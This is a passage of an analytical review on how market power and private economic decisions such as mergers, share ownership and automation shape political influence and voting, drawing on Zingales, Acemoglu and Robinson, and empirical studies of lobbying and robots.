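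The new owners, the oligarchs, gained great political influence for a time. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the sales destroyed support for reform because the gains went to the well connected. They argue that the sales also helped Vladimir Putin, because resentment made his authoritarian strategy popular and so few people owned the assets that the security services could easily take back control.

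The sales have been defended on both political and economic grounds. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, as the previous section described, expected privatization to get politicians out of companies. In 2004, Shleifer and Treisman responded to the charge that the oligarchs had stripped their companies of assets. They cited audited accounts showing that those assets had grown dramatically, especially since 1998, and investment of hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Acemoglu and Robinson do not dispute this, and they agree that privatization was at first good for the economy. Their complaint is about its political effects, which the investment figures do not address. The first defence does address them, but events did not bear it out, since politicians lost control of many companies and then regained it.

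Defenders of privatization can still reasonably blame the way it was carried out. Textbooks don't recommend auctions that disqualify outside bidders, and Acemoglu and Robinson themselves say that the form of the privatization mattered particularly. A fair sale might have had other political effects. We also can't observe what would have happened if Russia had kept its oil companies, in which case Putin would have inherited them without having to fight the oligarchs for them.

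### Broken coalitions

Kofi Busia became prime minister of Ghana in 1969 and inherited an economic crisis. His government kept the currency overvalued and held down what farmers earned, which gave the politically powerful cities cheap food and paid for jobs and favours. By 1971 the country was short of foreign exchange. Under pressure from the International Monetary Fund, Busia signed an agreement on 27 December that included a 44 percent devaluation. Riots and demonstrations followed, and two weeks later the army overthrew him and immediately reversed the devaluation.

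Sierra Leone later went through a slower and much bloodier version. Siaka Stevens, the former mining minister, bought support with jobs and contracts from 1968, and passed the presidency to Joseph Momoh in 1985. The political scientist William Reno argues that IMF austerity took away the money Momoh used to keep his allies loyal. In 1990 Momoh sent the army to seize the diamond areas instead, and resentment in the east helped fuel a ten-year civil war. Douglass North and his co-authors argue more generally that in poor countries with weak institutions, rents stop armed elites from fighting one another, so a reform that removes the rents may bring disorder rather than a competitive market.

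Busia fell two weeks after the devaluation, so it probably contributed to the coup. But the army had already removed one Ghanaian leader, Kwame Nkrumah, in 1966, and Acemoglu and Robinson say that the old policies had made a currency crisis unavoidable. Busia might have fallen even if he had refused the IMF. Before recommending a devaluation, an adviser needs to know who benefits from the overvalued currency and whether the government can survive once those benefits end.

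### Policies and private decisions

Most of these cases begin with a government. The table separates the decision that started each one from the private choices that followed.

| Case | Who took the first decision | Private choices that carried the effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brazilian strikes | Workers at a truck factory | Joining the strikes and the new party |
| American unions | Congress, later administrations and state legislatures | Joining a union, paying dues |
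| Gold in Victoria | The British colonial government | Leaving a job to dig, organising against the fee |
| Diamonds in Sierra Leone | The colonial government | Few, since one company held the rights |
| Atlantic trade | Merchants and privateers | Investing in voyages, financing the king's enemies |
| American finance | Congress, regulators and courts | Merging banks, inventing new securities |
| Russian privatization | The government | Banks buying the shares they were selling |
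| Ghana's devaluation | The government, under IMF pressure | Rioting against higher prices |

Only the strikes and the Atlantic voyages clearly start with people making economic decisions for themselves. Even the voyages depended on politics, because English merchants could profit only where Parliament had kept trade open. The cases are therefore more informative about laws than about private decisions, and none exactly matches an employer who replaces staff without any change in the law.

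The right-to-work study comes closest to measuring how small private choices add up. A single worker who stops paying dues saves some money and doesn't change any election. But when enough workers stop, their union has less to spend, and Feigenbaum and colleagues found that unions then moved resources from politics to recruiting and keeping members. Legislation prompted these choices. Choices prompted by a change in technology could have a similar cumulative effect, but the study's comparison of border counties provides no evidence on that.

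## How market power and political power reinforce each other

Zingales argues that a firm's influence over the law grows with its market power, and that the firm can then use this influence to protect its market power. In his theory, private firms can start this cycle without any government reform. He calls it the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that came to rule Florence.

### Where a firm's power comes from

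A wheat farm that sells alongside ten thousand others has almost no power. If it charges more than the market price, buyers go elsewhere, and if it underpays its workers, they leave. It is also unlikely to lobby, because it would get only a ten-thousandth of any gain and competition leaves it no spare profit to spend. ProMarket, a blog that Zingales helps edit, gives both reasons for not lobbying in its summary of his paper. An industry of small firms can still gain influence by lobbying together, as farmers in many countries do when they win subsidies through their associations.

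Firms gain power over one another when their contracts have gaps. Suppose a carmaker orders a press built to its own design. Before signing, it could have chosen any of a dozen builders. Halfway through the work, this builder can finish the press for another $400,000. The finished press would be worth $1.2 million to the carmaker, but nobody else would pay more than $300,000 for it half-built. The two firms will therefore make $500,000 more by finishing the press together than by parting. If steel prices then double and the contract does not mention steel, they have to bargain over that money. The result depends on who owns the half-built press, how long each side can wait and how quickly a court would act. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart called the right to decide what a contract leaves open the "residual right of control".

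Zingales extends this reasoning to politics. Laws have gaps too, and a firm that can press a legislator, regulator or judge when a gap appears can take a larger share of the money at stake. Where bribery is illegal, firms commonly press officials by letting them expect a good job later. This works only if the firm has well-paid jobs to offer and officials believe it will survive. At the height of the financial crisis, he writes, offers from Citigroup were not very credible because people doubted that the bank would survive, while JPMorgan Chase looked sure to last. A firm with market power can meet both conditions more easily, so it has more influence even if it spends nothing.

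A firm with market power also has more need of political influence, because a government can take much of its profit without shutting it down. Suppose a firm sells for $10 something that costs $6 to make. If the government takes $3 of the $4 margin, the firm will still produce, whereas a competitive firm with no margin would close. ProMarket points out that governments have tended to expropriate oil companies and natural monopolies for this reason, and that a democratic government can justify doing so as correcting an abuse. Firms with high margins therefore try to gain influence before the government acts.

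Companies then use their political influence to protect their profit margins. The East India Company started in 1600 with a 15-year monopoly. When Parliament chartered a rival, some of the Company's shareholders bought enough of the rival's shares to force a merger. The Company then lent the Treasury £3.2 million and got its monopoly back, supposedly for a few years. It lobbied and bribed for renewal whenever the term ran out, and it kept its monopoly on the tea trade until 1833. Profits from the monopoly, which the state had granted, helped pay for renewing it.

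Most market advantages are temporary. The video rental chain Blockbuster had a network of stores that rivals could not easily copy, but it lost that advantage when people began to rent films over the internet. Zingales doesn't object to temporary market power, because the hope of gaining it drives innovation. He worries about firms that lobby instead of innovating.

Zingales doesn't estimate how strong the feedback is, and weak feedback fades out. If an extra $10 million of monopoly profit buys influence worth $5 million, which buys influence worth another $2.5 million, and so on, the total never passes $20 million. If the first $10 million instead buys influence worth $12 million, and each round grows at the same rate, the total keeps growing until something outside the process intervenes. In the United States, by his account, that intervention was about four decades of reform, from the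 Progressive Era through the New Deal.

### What makes a firm influential

Zingales names four sources of a firm's political influence. The first is its ability to make credible long-term promises, which depends on how likely it is to survive. The second is its hold on specialised jobs. A nuclear engineer who works for a regulator has few possible employers outside government and will hesitate to offend them. The third is its ability to present its own interest as a noble cause, as the mortgage company Fannie Mae did with the goal that every American should be able to borrow for a house. The fourth is its ability to shape its public image through jobs, advertising, research funding, or ownership of data and media.

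Size and concentration strengthen all four, and the concentration can be in a market other than the one where the firm sells. A town's main employer has great influence there even if it sells its goods in a competitive market elsewhere.

The circle also depends on a country's institutions. In both the working paper and the version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* (2017), Zingales says there are six such factors but lists five: the main source of political power, the media market, the independence of prosecutors and judges, campaign finance law and the dominant ideology. The missing one is probably electoral law, which both versions discuss alongside campaign finance. Zingales thinks proportional representation lets new parties in, but also makes it easier for a special interest to take over a small party. He also warns that companies, like governments, can censor the media, especially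 in small countries where a few well-connected families own the newspapers.

He believes that American firms have gained influence over the last three decades, partly because they have grown. More than 75 percent of US industries became more concentrated in the two decades before he wrote. Concentration need not mean market power, so he relies most on the economist Simcha Barkai's estimate of profits as a share of GDP, where profits are what remains after paying workers and the cost of capital. That share was 2 percent in 1984. For 2014, Barkai's working paper puts it at 16 percent and the journal version at 6 percent. He also argues that regulation has become more complex, which helps insiders, and that Democrats have become less hostile to business. Neither change is a result of market power alone, so firms could have gained influence even if market power and political power did not reinforce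 each other.

### The Citigroup merger

In April 1998 the bank Citicorp and the insurer Travelers announced a record $70 billion merger to form Citigroup. American law did not allow banks to merge with insurance companies. Sandy Weill, who ran Travelers, said that after talks with the Federal Reserve and the Treasury he believed "this will not be a problem."

Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin worked hard to persuade his fellow Democrats to change the law. In July 1999 the House of Representatives passed its version of the bill by 343 votes to 86, and Rubin left the Treasury the next day. On 18 October Citigroup hired him at $15 million a year, with no operating responsibility.

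Zingales doesn't show that anyone promised Rubin a job while he was in office. Rubin may have favoured the change on its merits, and the size of the majority suggests that the bill had support well beyond one bank. But the theory does not require an explicit promise, because if officials can see that large banks hire people who have been helpful, they can expect similar treatment. The merger is better evidence of influence than the job, because the two companies went ahead with a deal that the law did not allow and correctly expected the law to change.

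### Why so little money goes into politics

In 2014 Google had $80 billion in revenue and spent $16 million on lobbying, or 2 cents for every $100. If that lobbying had stopped a single rule that would have cost the company 1 percent of its revenue, it would have saved $800 million, fifty times what Google spent. The economist Gordon Tullock drew attention in 1972 to the puzzle of why firms spend so little on political influence if it is so valuable. The puzzle is a problem for the view that money buys policy.

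Zingales gives two reasons why firms might spend little on political influence. The general public is so badly organised that firms can win with very little effort, and firms may not need to pay officials if they can threaten them. He writes that nobody would measure the Mafia's power by the bribes it pays, since a successful boss rarely has to carry out his threats. Similarly, a company can threaten to shut an official out of the business world after he leaves office. In the working paper, Zingales treats the rarity of such ostracism as proof that the threat works. In the journal version, he says only that the rarity is consistent with an effective threat. This weaker claim is more defensible, because ostracism would also be rare if there were no threat.

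In "Towards a Political Theory of the Firm", Luigi Zingales concludes that we should judge the power of corporations by outcomes rather than spending. Congress has extended copyright each time Disney's rights to Mickey Mouse were about to expire. The extensions applied even to works by authors long dead, who could not be encouraged to write more. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission concluded that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in search, but the commissioners voted unanimously to drop the case, while European authorities pursued theirs. Employees of Google and associated entities visited the White House 427 times between Barack Obama's first inauguration and October 2015.

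These outcomes show that a firm got what it wanted, but not why. Commissioners can reject a staff recommendation because they think they would lose in court, and European competition law differs from American law. Zingales only wonders whether the visits played a role. Judging by outcomes can also create selection bias, since we remember the law that Disney won and not the ones it failed to get. To test whether influence affects decisions, a researcher needs to choose decisions without regard to who won and compare firms with more and less influence.

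Two of the studies that Zingales cites come closer to this. Brown and Huang (2017) found that the share prices of companies whose executives visited the White House rose an extra 1 percent over the next two months. Investors apparently expected some benefit, though companies with good prospects may also get more invitations. Lambert (2015) found that regulators were 44.7 percent less likely to begin enforcement actions against banks that lobbied. This is a large gap in an important outcome, and it doesn't depend on how much the banks spent. But banks that lobby may differ from other banks in other ways, so the figure doesn't show how much of the gap lobbying caused. In their article on mergers, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti instead measure what firms spend on lobbying.

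### A model in which the circle stops

In *Market Competition and Political Influence*, Callander, Foarta and Sugaya (2022) formally model this cycle and find that it stops by itself, though at a bad outcome. Two firms compete each year, and the leader has lower costs because its technology is better. Each year the leader first decides whether to pay for a further improvement. A policymaker who wants income for herself then decides whether to impose a minimum technology standard that only the leader can meet, which shuts the follower out of the market for that year. In return, the leader pays her a fixed share of the difference between its profit as a monopolist and its profit with a competitor. If she does not protect the leader, the follower competes and catches up by one step.

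At first, market power and political power reinforce each other as Zingales describes. A firm with a small lead gets political protection, which stops its rival from catching up while the firm moves further ahead. But as the lead grows, the firm needs protection less, because it would beat the rival anyway, so it pays the policymaker less. The policymaker therefore doesn't want the firm to get too far ahead.

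The figures below, in millions of dollars a year, are invented to show how this works.

| | Present lead | One improvement later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader's profit as a monopolist | 20 | 25 |
| Leader's profit with a competitor | 16 | 22 |
| Value of protection | 4 | 3 |
| Value of protection after the follower catches up one step | 5 | 4.5 |

Suppose the policymaker takes half the value of protection and values income in any year at three-quarters of the same income a year earlier. At the present lead, she can receive 2 a year starting now, worth 8 to her in total, or give up this year's income and receive 2.5 a year starting next year, worth 7.5, so she protects the leader. After one more improvement, the choice is between 1.5 a year starting now, worth 6, and 2.25 a year starting next year, worth 6.75, so she would let the follower back in.

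The leader can foresee this. In the main version of the model, it considers only the current year's profit, and with protection it now keeps 18. Suppose the improvement costs 4.5. If protection were guaranteed, the leader would make the improvement and end up with 19. Because it would lose protection and end up with 17.5, it doesn't. A monopolist whose position didn't depend on politics would have made the improvement, because its profit would rise by 5, and so would a firm facing competition, whose profit would rise by 6. Customers get a permanent monopoly and older technology than either of those firms would have given them.

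Callander and colleagues see a resemblance to their model in the history of AT&T, which became a protected and closely regulated telephone monopoly after an agreement with the government in 1913. It later underinvested in its network. Mobile phones were ready for sale in the early 1970s, but the Federal Communications Commission did not approve them until 1983. It then required two providers in each area, although AT&T had wanted to be the only one, so moving into the new technology exposed the company to competition. Callander and colleagues do not claim that AT&T's history matches the model step by step, and nobody can observe what the company would have invested without regulation.

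The result changes if the follower gives up for good after being shut out for several years in a row. The policymaker then has to let it back in from time to time to keep it alive, and the leader improves its technology because it knows it will face competition in those years. The follower eventually leaves anyway, and the leader becomes an unprotected monopolist with good technology and no reason to pay anyone. An observer would think it had earned its position, though political protection helped. Callander and colleagues offer this as another answer to Tullock's puzzle. There may be little money in politics because dominant firms no longer need help.

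This answer conflicts with Zingales's argument that firms need more influence as their market power grows, because the two assume different state powers. In Callander and colleagues' model, the policymaker can offer or withhold protection but can't tax away the leader's profits or break it up, so a firm with a long lead has nothing to fear from her. In Zingales's argument, the firm fears expropriation. Callander and colleagues acknowledge that their answer depends on these limits, and note that large technology companies greatly increased their lobbying as calls for antitrust action grew. This supports Zingales's argument, at least for firms the government might break up.

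The model also leaves out a good deal, including voters and any way for the follower to outbid the leader. But it shows that the feedback can exist without growing forever, and that where it stops depends on the policymaker's interests as well as the firm's.

### Influence without lobbying

A firm can also influence politicians through people who depend on it. Gratton and Lee begin a paper on market power by quoting Mark MacGann, formerly Uber's head of public policy, on how the company responded when politicians tried to stop it: "We weaponized our customers." A council that bans a service has to answer to everyone who uses it, so having more customers gives a company more influence, whatever it spends.

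The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that governments need firms to invest and hire, because voters blame governments for unemployment, but can't order them to do so in a market economy. Officials therefore avoid policies that would discourage investors, often before any firm complains. *The Political Economy of Charles E. Lindblom*, an article on his work, separates this argument about the privileged power of business from his further claim that the large corporation fits "oddly" with democratic theory. The first argument does not depend on market power. If ten thousand small firms each decide that a new tax makes expansion unprofitable, they will worry a finance minister as much as one large firm that threatens to leave, even if none of them is thinking about politics.

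Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, tested the logic of this claim with a formal model. They concluded that once the right taxes and transfers are in place, a government can choose almost any division of consumption between workers and owners without reducing investment. For example, suppose a 50 percent tax lets owners deduct everything they invest, and an owner can invest $100 and get back $120. The investment costs her $50 after the deduction and returns $60 after tax. She still earns 20 percent, so she still invests.

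Their second conclusion is that a policy that does no harm once it is in force can still reduce investment while people are waiting for it. If the same tax begins next year, an owner who invests $100 today gets no deduction, and the tax will leave her only $60 of the $120 she earns back. She would do better to spend the money now, so investment falls between the announcement and the start of the tax, which is when the government is most likely to be under pressure to withdraw it. In the long run, the state depends on private investors less than Lindblom feared, but a reformer has to get through the transition first.

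### The balance between firms and the state

Zingales wants firms to keep a voice in politics. Without one, he argues, unions and other groups could tilt policy too far against firms, and nobody would be strong enough to defend property against the government. He wants a "goldilocks" balance of power between the state and firms. A state that is too weak can't enforce property rights, so firms collapse or use private violence. A state that is too strong takes what firms earn, and firms that are too strong rewrite property law to suit themselves.

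At one extreme he places communist dictatorships, where the state absorbed economic power, and at the other Bengal under the East India Company, which became the de facto ruler. In between are patronage regimes such as Suharto's Indonesia, where politicians hand out monopolies, and countries where rich businessmen control politics, such as Italy under Silvio Berlusconi. These two regimes produce similar results, and countries move between them, as Russia did from Boris Yeltsin to Vladimir Putin. Scandinavia today and the United States in the second half of the twentieth century come closest to a balance. Scandinavian firms face foreign competition because their home markets are small, while America's size once made it hard for any group of producers to "own" the government.

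If firms have political influence, someone has to decide how they use it. In *Corporate Democracy*, Zingales (2024) rejects Milton Friedman's assumption that shareholders mostly want as much money as possible. Shareholders also live under the political system that their firms affect, so he thinks managers should serve shareholders' welfare and not just the share price. Managers would then consider the political externality, but only the part that falls on shareholders, and people who own no shares would still have no say.

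A blogger who had read only the abstract of Zingales's paper objected that churches, unions and charities also lobby, and that a smaller government would give all of them less to lobby for. This is plausible for subsidies and licences, but a smaller government would not have helped the people of Bengal, where the East India Company had taken over the functions of government.

An article from the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) raises a harder objection. It grants that strong states may expropriate firms but argues that Zingales overlooked the danger that officials may push firms to serve their political ends. In its account, civil servants loyal to a party can loosen or tighten the rules for a company, and managers who notice this may signal their loyalty through donations, advertising and public statements. The article largely asserts that civil servants behave this way.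 Its examples, such as pandemic closures and rent moratoria, show that officials had great discretion over business, not that they used it for a party. Zingales also did not ignore overbearing states, since his patronage regimes are a case of politicians controlling business. But he says much less about politicians who use firms for political ends than about firms that use politicians for profit.

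Economists have long disagreed about whether firms or politicians have more bargaining power. In George Stigler's 1971 account, the industry makes the demands and keeps all the gains from protection. Fred McChesney argued in 1987 that politicians take the gains instead if they can make demands of firms. Callander and colleagues assume an intermediate case, in which the policymaker takes a fixed share of the gains.

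Donation records don't show whether a large company gave money to win a favour or to avoid a reprisal, so they can't settle whether firms have more power over officials or officials over firms. The answer affects what a government should do about large firms. If firms have more power, breaking them up would weaken their influence over the state, but if officials do, the smaller firms that remain would be easier to coerce.

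## Measured political effects of mergers, shareholding and automation

Totals of political spending can't settle who has power over whom, so it is more useful to study how political behaviour changes after a private decision such as a merger, a share purchase or the installation of robots.

Studies of these private decisions measure their effects on three things: people's opinions and votes, a group's political influence (usually measured by its spending), and what governments do, from a single enforcement decision to a constitution. Evidence for one effect is weak evidence for the others, since a firm can double its lobbying and still lose, and voters can replace a government without changing the policy they disliked.

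### Mergers and lobbying

Cowgill, Prat and Valletti begin with a model of why a merger might increase lobbying. Suppose a product costs $1 to make and sells for $10 minus $1 for every unit on the market. Two rival producers would earn $18 in total, and a single producer would earn $20.25. Suppose a tariff on a foreign substitute then raises the price by $1 at any given quantity. The rivals' joint profit rises by $4.22, but the single producer's rises by $4.75, because the rivals lose some of the benefit by competing with each other. The tariff is worth an eighth more to the producers after they merge, so they have more reason to lobby for it.

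To test whether mergers increase lobbying, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti used data from 1999 to 2017 on American companies that publish accounts. A merged company is larger than either of its parts, so it would seem to lobby more even if nothing else had changed. They therefore combined, from the start of the period, the lobbying spending of firms that would eventually merge. If one firm spent $100,000 and the other $50,000, only spending above $150,000 after the merger would count as an increase.

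Companies that merge also differ from those that don't. They spent an average of $334,000 on lobbying every half-year, against $21,000 for the rest. To account for this, the study first compares each unit with itself before and after a merger, controlling for revenue, industry trends and each firm's habits over the four-year election cycle. The second method uses merger waves. A company that earned most of its revenue in an industry that later had a wave was more likely to merge, for reasons partly outside its control.

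The table shows the estimated effect of one merger, with standard errors in brackets. The true effect probably lies within about two standard errors of the estimate. A PAC, or political action committee, is the fund an American company uses to donate to candidates.

| Effect of one merger | Event study | Merger waves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lobbying per half-year | +$69,000 (28,000) | +$179,000 (55,000) |
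| PAC donations per half-year | +$3,900 (2,500) | +$9,400 (5,000) |
| Chance of starting an in-house lobbying team | +1.5 points (0.4) | +7.3 points (2.3) |
| Chance of starting a PAC | +1.7 points (0.4) | +4.6 points (2.9) |

Both methods show that lobbying rises after mergers, but their estimates of the increase differ, and the event study alone is consistent with an increase of anywhere from about $14,000 to $124,000 per half-year. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti estimate the increase at roughly 15 to 35 percent of what merging firms usually spend. It is larger for big firms and for mergers within one industry, as their model predicts. The evidence on donations is much weaker.

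The effect on starting a lobbying team may matter more than the dollar figures. Only 8 percent of the companies lobbied at the beginning of the period, but a company that sets up its own team lobbies in 87 percent of the remaining half-years. Trade associations also spend more when firms in their industry merge, by about $209,000 per half-year for each merger (standard error $85,000). That estimate uses only about 2,200 observations, a hundredth as many as the company estimates.

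A merged company might instead lobby in self-defence because its size attracts hostile attention, which would fit the view that officials pressure firms. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti used a measure of how much time companies spend discussing political risk in their quarterly calls with investors, and found no increase after mergers. This weakens the self-defence explanation but does not rule it out, because only about a third of the sample holds such calls and an executive who feared a regulator might not say so in public. Companies also did not lobby noticeably more in the six months before a merger, as they would have if they were mainly trying to get it approved.

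Both methods are observational, so another factor could explain the results. Cheap foreign competition, for example, could push an industry both to merge and to lobby. The results are similar after controlling for anything that affects a whole industry in a given half-year, but this does not account for pressures on individual companies. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti also cite McCarty and Shahshahani (2023), who found no strong relationship between how concentrated an industry is and how concentrated its lobbying is.

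The spending data are also incomplete. Equitable Growth's *New research suggests connections between market concentration and the exercise of political* notes that much lobbying goes unreported and that a merged firm may get better at exerting influence outside traditional lobbying. Both problems could make the study understate the effect. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti call their results "far from conclusive" and leave it to later work to find out which policies the extra money is meant to change.

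### Shareholders and political donations

Institutional investors, such as index-fund companies, owned 6 percent of the shares in listed American companies in 1950 and 65 percent in 2017. In *Investing in influence*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2025) examined whether companies' political donations come to resemble those of their large investors. They matched the 1980–2018 holdings of investors managing at least $100 million with PAC donations to winning U.S. House candidates.

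Even before an investor bought a large stake, a company was somewhat more likely to donate to a politician the investor supported than to one the investor didn't. After the investor bought at least 1 percent of the shares, the difference grew by 1.3 percentage points, or 31 percent. The increase is highly statistically significant, but its size varies with the controls used, reaching up to 54 percent. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti cite an earlier version of the paper in which the probability of donating to the same politician doubled.

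Bertrand and colleagues tested whether investors were buying into companies whose politics were already moving toward their own. They looked at purchases that follow when a company joins a stock index such as the S&P 500, because funds that track the index have to buy the shares whatever they think of the company. The estimates for these purchases are almost the same, at 1.2 and 1.3 points, and donations did not begin to converge beforehand. When investors sold their whole stake, the similarity declined. Companies' donations also changed more around the time of a purchase than investors' donations did, so the companies probably adjusted to the investors.

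The pattern was stronger for more partisan investors and when a company's shareholders were about to vote on contentious proposals, which is when managers most need large investors' support. Companies also shifted their donations away from politicians on the committees that matter most to their business. Bertrand and colleagues conclude that fund managers' personal politics are an important motive, and that raising the companies' profits probably is not.

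This complicates Zingales's proposal that managers should serve shareholders' welfare as well as the share price. Most people own shares through a fund, and someone has to tell the company what those people want. In this study, the fund managers' views seem to have reached the company, while an index fund's clients most likely did not know this was happening.

Bertrand and colleagues also estimate how much the effect amplifies an investor's political giving. The average investor holds at least 1 percent of 48 companies. If each company is 1.3 percentage points more likely to donate to a politician the investor supports, every donation by the investor leads to about 0.6 more from those companies, adding 63 percent to the investor's giving. This estimate assumes that the investor has the same influence in all 48 companies.

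The extra donations are small in dollar terms. Investors with a PAC give an average of about $2,100 to each of 35 politicians in a two-year cycle, or roughly $74,000 in total, so the increase would come to about $47,000. Only 6 percent of the investors have a PAC. Bertrand and colleagues treat donations as a sign of wider political activity, and they find that lobbying converges in a similar way. They don't study whether any politician voted differently as a result, and they have no direct evidence on whether the public is worse off.

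### Shares and voters

Owning shares can also change how people vote. Jha and Shayo (2019, *Valuing Peace*) gave randomly chosen likely voters in Israel either Israeli or Palestinian financial assets before the 2015 election and rewarded them for trading actively for up to seven weeks. Because the selection was random, the result can't be explained by peace-minded people being more inclined to invest. The researchers gave participants no political messages.

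Participants who received assets moved toward parties more supportive of the peace process. Jha and Shayo found that this happened because trading reduced their opposition to concessions and changed their awareness of the wider economic risks of conflict, not because they had a direct financial reason to vote a particular way. Those with Palestinian assets were more likely to connect the assets' performance with peace, but they were less engaged in the experiment, and Israeli stocks did better during it. Israeli and Palestinian assets had similar effects overall.

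The experiment provides the strongest causal evidence among these studies, but it addresses the narrowest question. It shows that a person's financial position can change her vote, but not that enough people would change their votes to affect who governs. Ordinary investors, who choose their own shares and may ignore them for years, might also react differently from participants who were rewarded for trading.

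It also suggests a mechanism other than the shifts in power in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. The experiment changed what people wanted from politics without giving anyone an organisation or a vote. An employer that pays its staff in shares might affect policy in the same way, even if the distribution of power stayed the same.

### Robots and voters

Industrial robots are the best-studied case of a private technology decision with political effects. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, asked whether robots helped Donald Trump win the 2016 presidential election. They divided the mainland United States into 722 local labour markets and measured each one's exposure to robots by the formula

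exposure = sum over industries of (local share of workers in the industry in 2011) × (national rise in robots per thousand workers in that industry, 2011–2015)

Suppose a fifth of a town's workers build cars, and the car industry nationally adds 10 robots per thousand workers while other industries add none. The town's exposure is 2 robots per thousand workers, even if its own factory bought none. Using national figures keeps a local factory's problems from distorting the measure, but researchers then don't observe how many workers robots displaced in that town.

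Frey and colleagues compared exposure to robots with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with a Republican gain 0.294 standard deviations larger. Exposure alone would account for about 9 percent of the variation between places. The relationship remained when they controlled for demographics, manufacturing, trade, offshoring and routine work, and when they compared areas within the same state. They also used robot adoption in other countries to separate technological change from purely American causes, and concluded that the relationship was presumably causal.

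They also calculated from the same data that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency, if exposure to robots had not increased in the years before the election. They ask readers to treat this result with care, with good reason. Trump won each of the three states by less than one percentage point, so almost anything that helped him slightly could be called decisive. The calculation also holds everything else fixed, including how the candidates campaigned.

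The study compares places, so it can't show that the workers who lost out changed their votes. Their neighbours might have changed theirs instead, out of worry about the town. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) dealt with this by measuring individual voters' exposure to automation, in a study of 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They argued that automation creates winners and losers within the same area.

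A voter's current job is a poor measure of her exposure to automation, because someone who lost a factory job to a robot may now drive a delivery van and would look unaffected. Anelli and colleagues therefore used the labour market before automation to work out which jobs a person would probably have held. They combined this with scores for how easily each occupation can be automated and with the pace of robot adoption in each country and year.

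People more exposed to automation tended to support the radical right more. This held after Anelli and colleagues accounted for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional cultural attitudes and globalization. They also found that automation interacts with these factors, so treating economic and cultural explanations as rivals would be a mistake. However, the individual measure estimates how automation might have affected a person, and doesn't record whether she lost her job to a robot.

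Their earlier working paper, *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), gives some idea of how exposure to robots affects voting. People more exposed to robots thought their economic situation was worse, were less satisfied with government and democracy, and felt less able to influence politics. They were also turning to parties that promised a break with the political establishment.

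According to PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, the researchers see automation as one of several processes behind these political changes. Stanig suspects that the reaction took a right-wing form partly because trade unions had declined, and the team was collecting data on union membership to test this. The fall in the Democratic vote after American states passed right-to-work laws is consistent with his suspicion, but it is still a hypothesis. If it is right, the political effect of automation depends partly on whether displaced workers still have a union to influence whom they blame.

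### From influence to policy

Researchers have measured government action less often than the other two outcomes. The closest evidence concerns how officials treat particular firms, as in Lambert's finding on banks that lobbied. Brown and Huang's result on White House visits is less direct because it is based on share prices, not on what officials did.

Cowgill, Prat and Valletti cite other studies in which politically connected firms similarly have higher stock returns, receive government assistance more often and face less enforcement. In all of these cases, officials may be applying unchanged rules more gently to some firms. As with Lambert's banks, the connected firms may also differ from others in ways besides their connections. The evidence that donations benefit companies is mixed, as Bertrand and colleagues note, perhaps partly because companies do not always give for business reasons.

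The automation studies measure effects on voting but not on the policies that follow. Frey and colleagues point out that Trump barely mentioned technology in his campaign and did not pledge to halt it, although his promise to bring back mining and factory jobs implied some limit on automation. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 58 percent of Americans said there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can replace with machines, even if the machines are better and cheaper. Voters can therefore be angry about a technology's effects, support a policy to restrain it and elect someone who doesn't offer that policy.

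Protest has failed in the same way. Frey and colleagues cite Caprettini and Voth (2017), who found that during the Captain Swing riots in rural England in the 1830s, unrest was about 50 percent more likely where farmers had adopted threshing machines. When textile workers destroyed machinery between 1811 and 1813, the British government sent 12,000 troops against them, more than the Duke of Wellington had taken to fight Napoleon in the Peninsular War in 1808, and the machines continued to spread. New technology clearly affected political behaviour, but the resulting policy was the opposite of what the rioters wanted.

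The main statistical evidence linking private decisions to changes in institutions is still the work on Atlantic trade. The newer studies have far better data, but they follow firms and voters for a few decades at most, and institutions seldom change that quickly.

### How the sizes compare with the theories

In the earlier numerical example, k combines how much an economic choice shifts power with how much policy then changes in response. The merger study measures something close to the shift in power, though in dollars of lobbying, and the robot studies measure a shift in votes. None of these studies measures the policy response, so they can't be combined to give k. They support the view that private decisions have political effects, but an official couldn't use them to judge whether the effects are large enough to tax.

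Zingales's vicious circle has a similar gap. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti provide good evidence for the first half, in which economic consolidation leads to more political activity. For the circle to continue, that activity must also change policy in ways that increase profits, which their study doesn't cover. This second effect will be hard to measure. The merging companies had average revenue of about $6 billion a year, and on the smaller estimate a merger raised their lobbying spending by about $140,000 a year. A regulatory change that raised profits by 0.003 percent of revenue would cover that spending, and no researcher could detect a gain that small in a company's accounts.

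Small increases in lobbying per merger can add up across the economy. The study's figures imply roughly 3,000 mergers among the companies it follows. If each one permanently raised lobbying by $140,000 a year, the total increase would be a little over $400 million a year by 2017, or about a third of the growth in these companies' lobbying since 1999. The larger estimate, from merger waves, would attribute about nine-tenths of the growth to mergers. That share is implausibly high, probably because this method mostly picks up mergers of large firms, whose lobbying rises more than average after a merger.

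Cowgill, Prat and Valletti find that mergers raise lobbying more among larger firms. This favours Zingales in his disagreement with Callander and colleagues over whether dominant firms still need political influence. But a merger is different from the technological lead in Callander and colleagues' model, and few mergers leave a firm so dominant that it no longer needs the government's help.

The automation studies are harder to reconcile with the idea that displaced workers lose de facto power, because robots led to political change through votes. But workers may lose their everyday influence over pay and labour law while their votes become more volatile and easier to win for politicians who oppose the existing order. None of the studies measured both effects in the same people, although Europeans exposed to automation became less confident in their political influence, which suggests that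 they noticed the loss.

Applying these results to AI means extending them to different jobs and workers. In the United States, robots have most affected men without a college degree, many of them in factory towns, and their votes moved toward the nationalist right. Frey and colleagues report that the decline in routine office work has especially affected women with intermediate levels of education, who may react differently or live in places where their votes matter less. They also note that their robot data leave out algorithms and other software, so the data would not capture an insurer replacing 400 claims handlers with AI agents.

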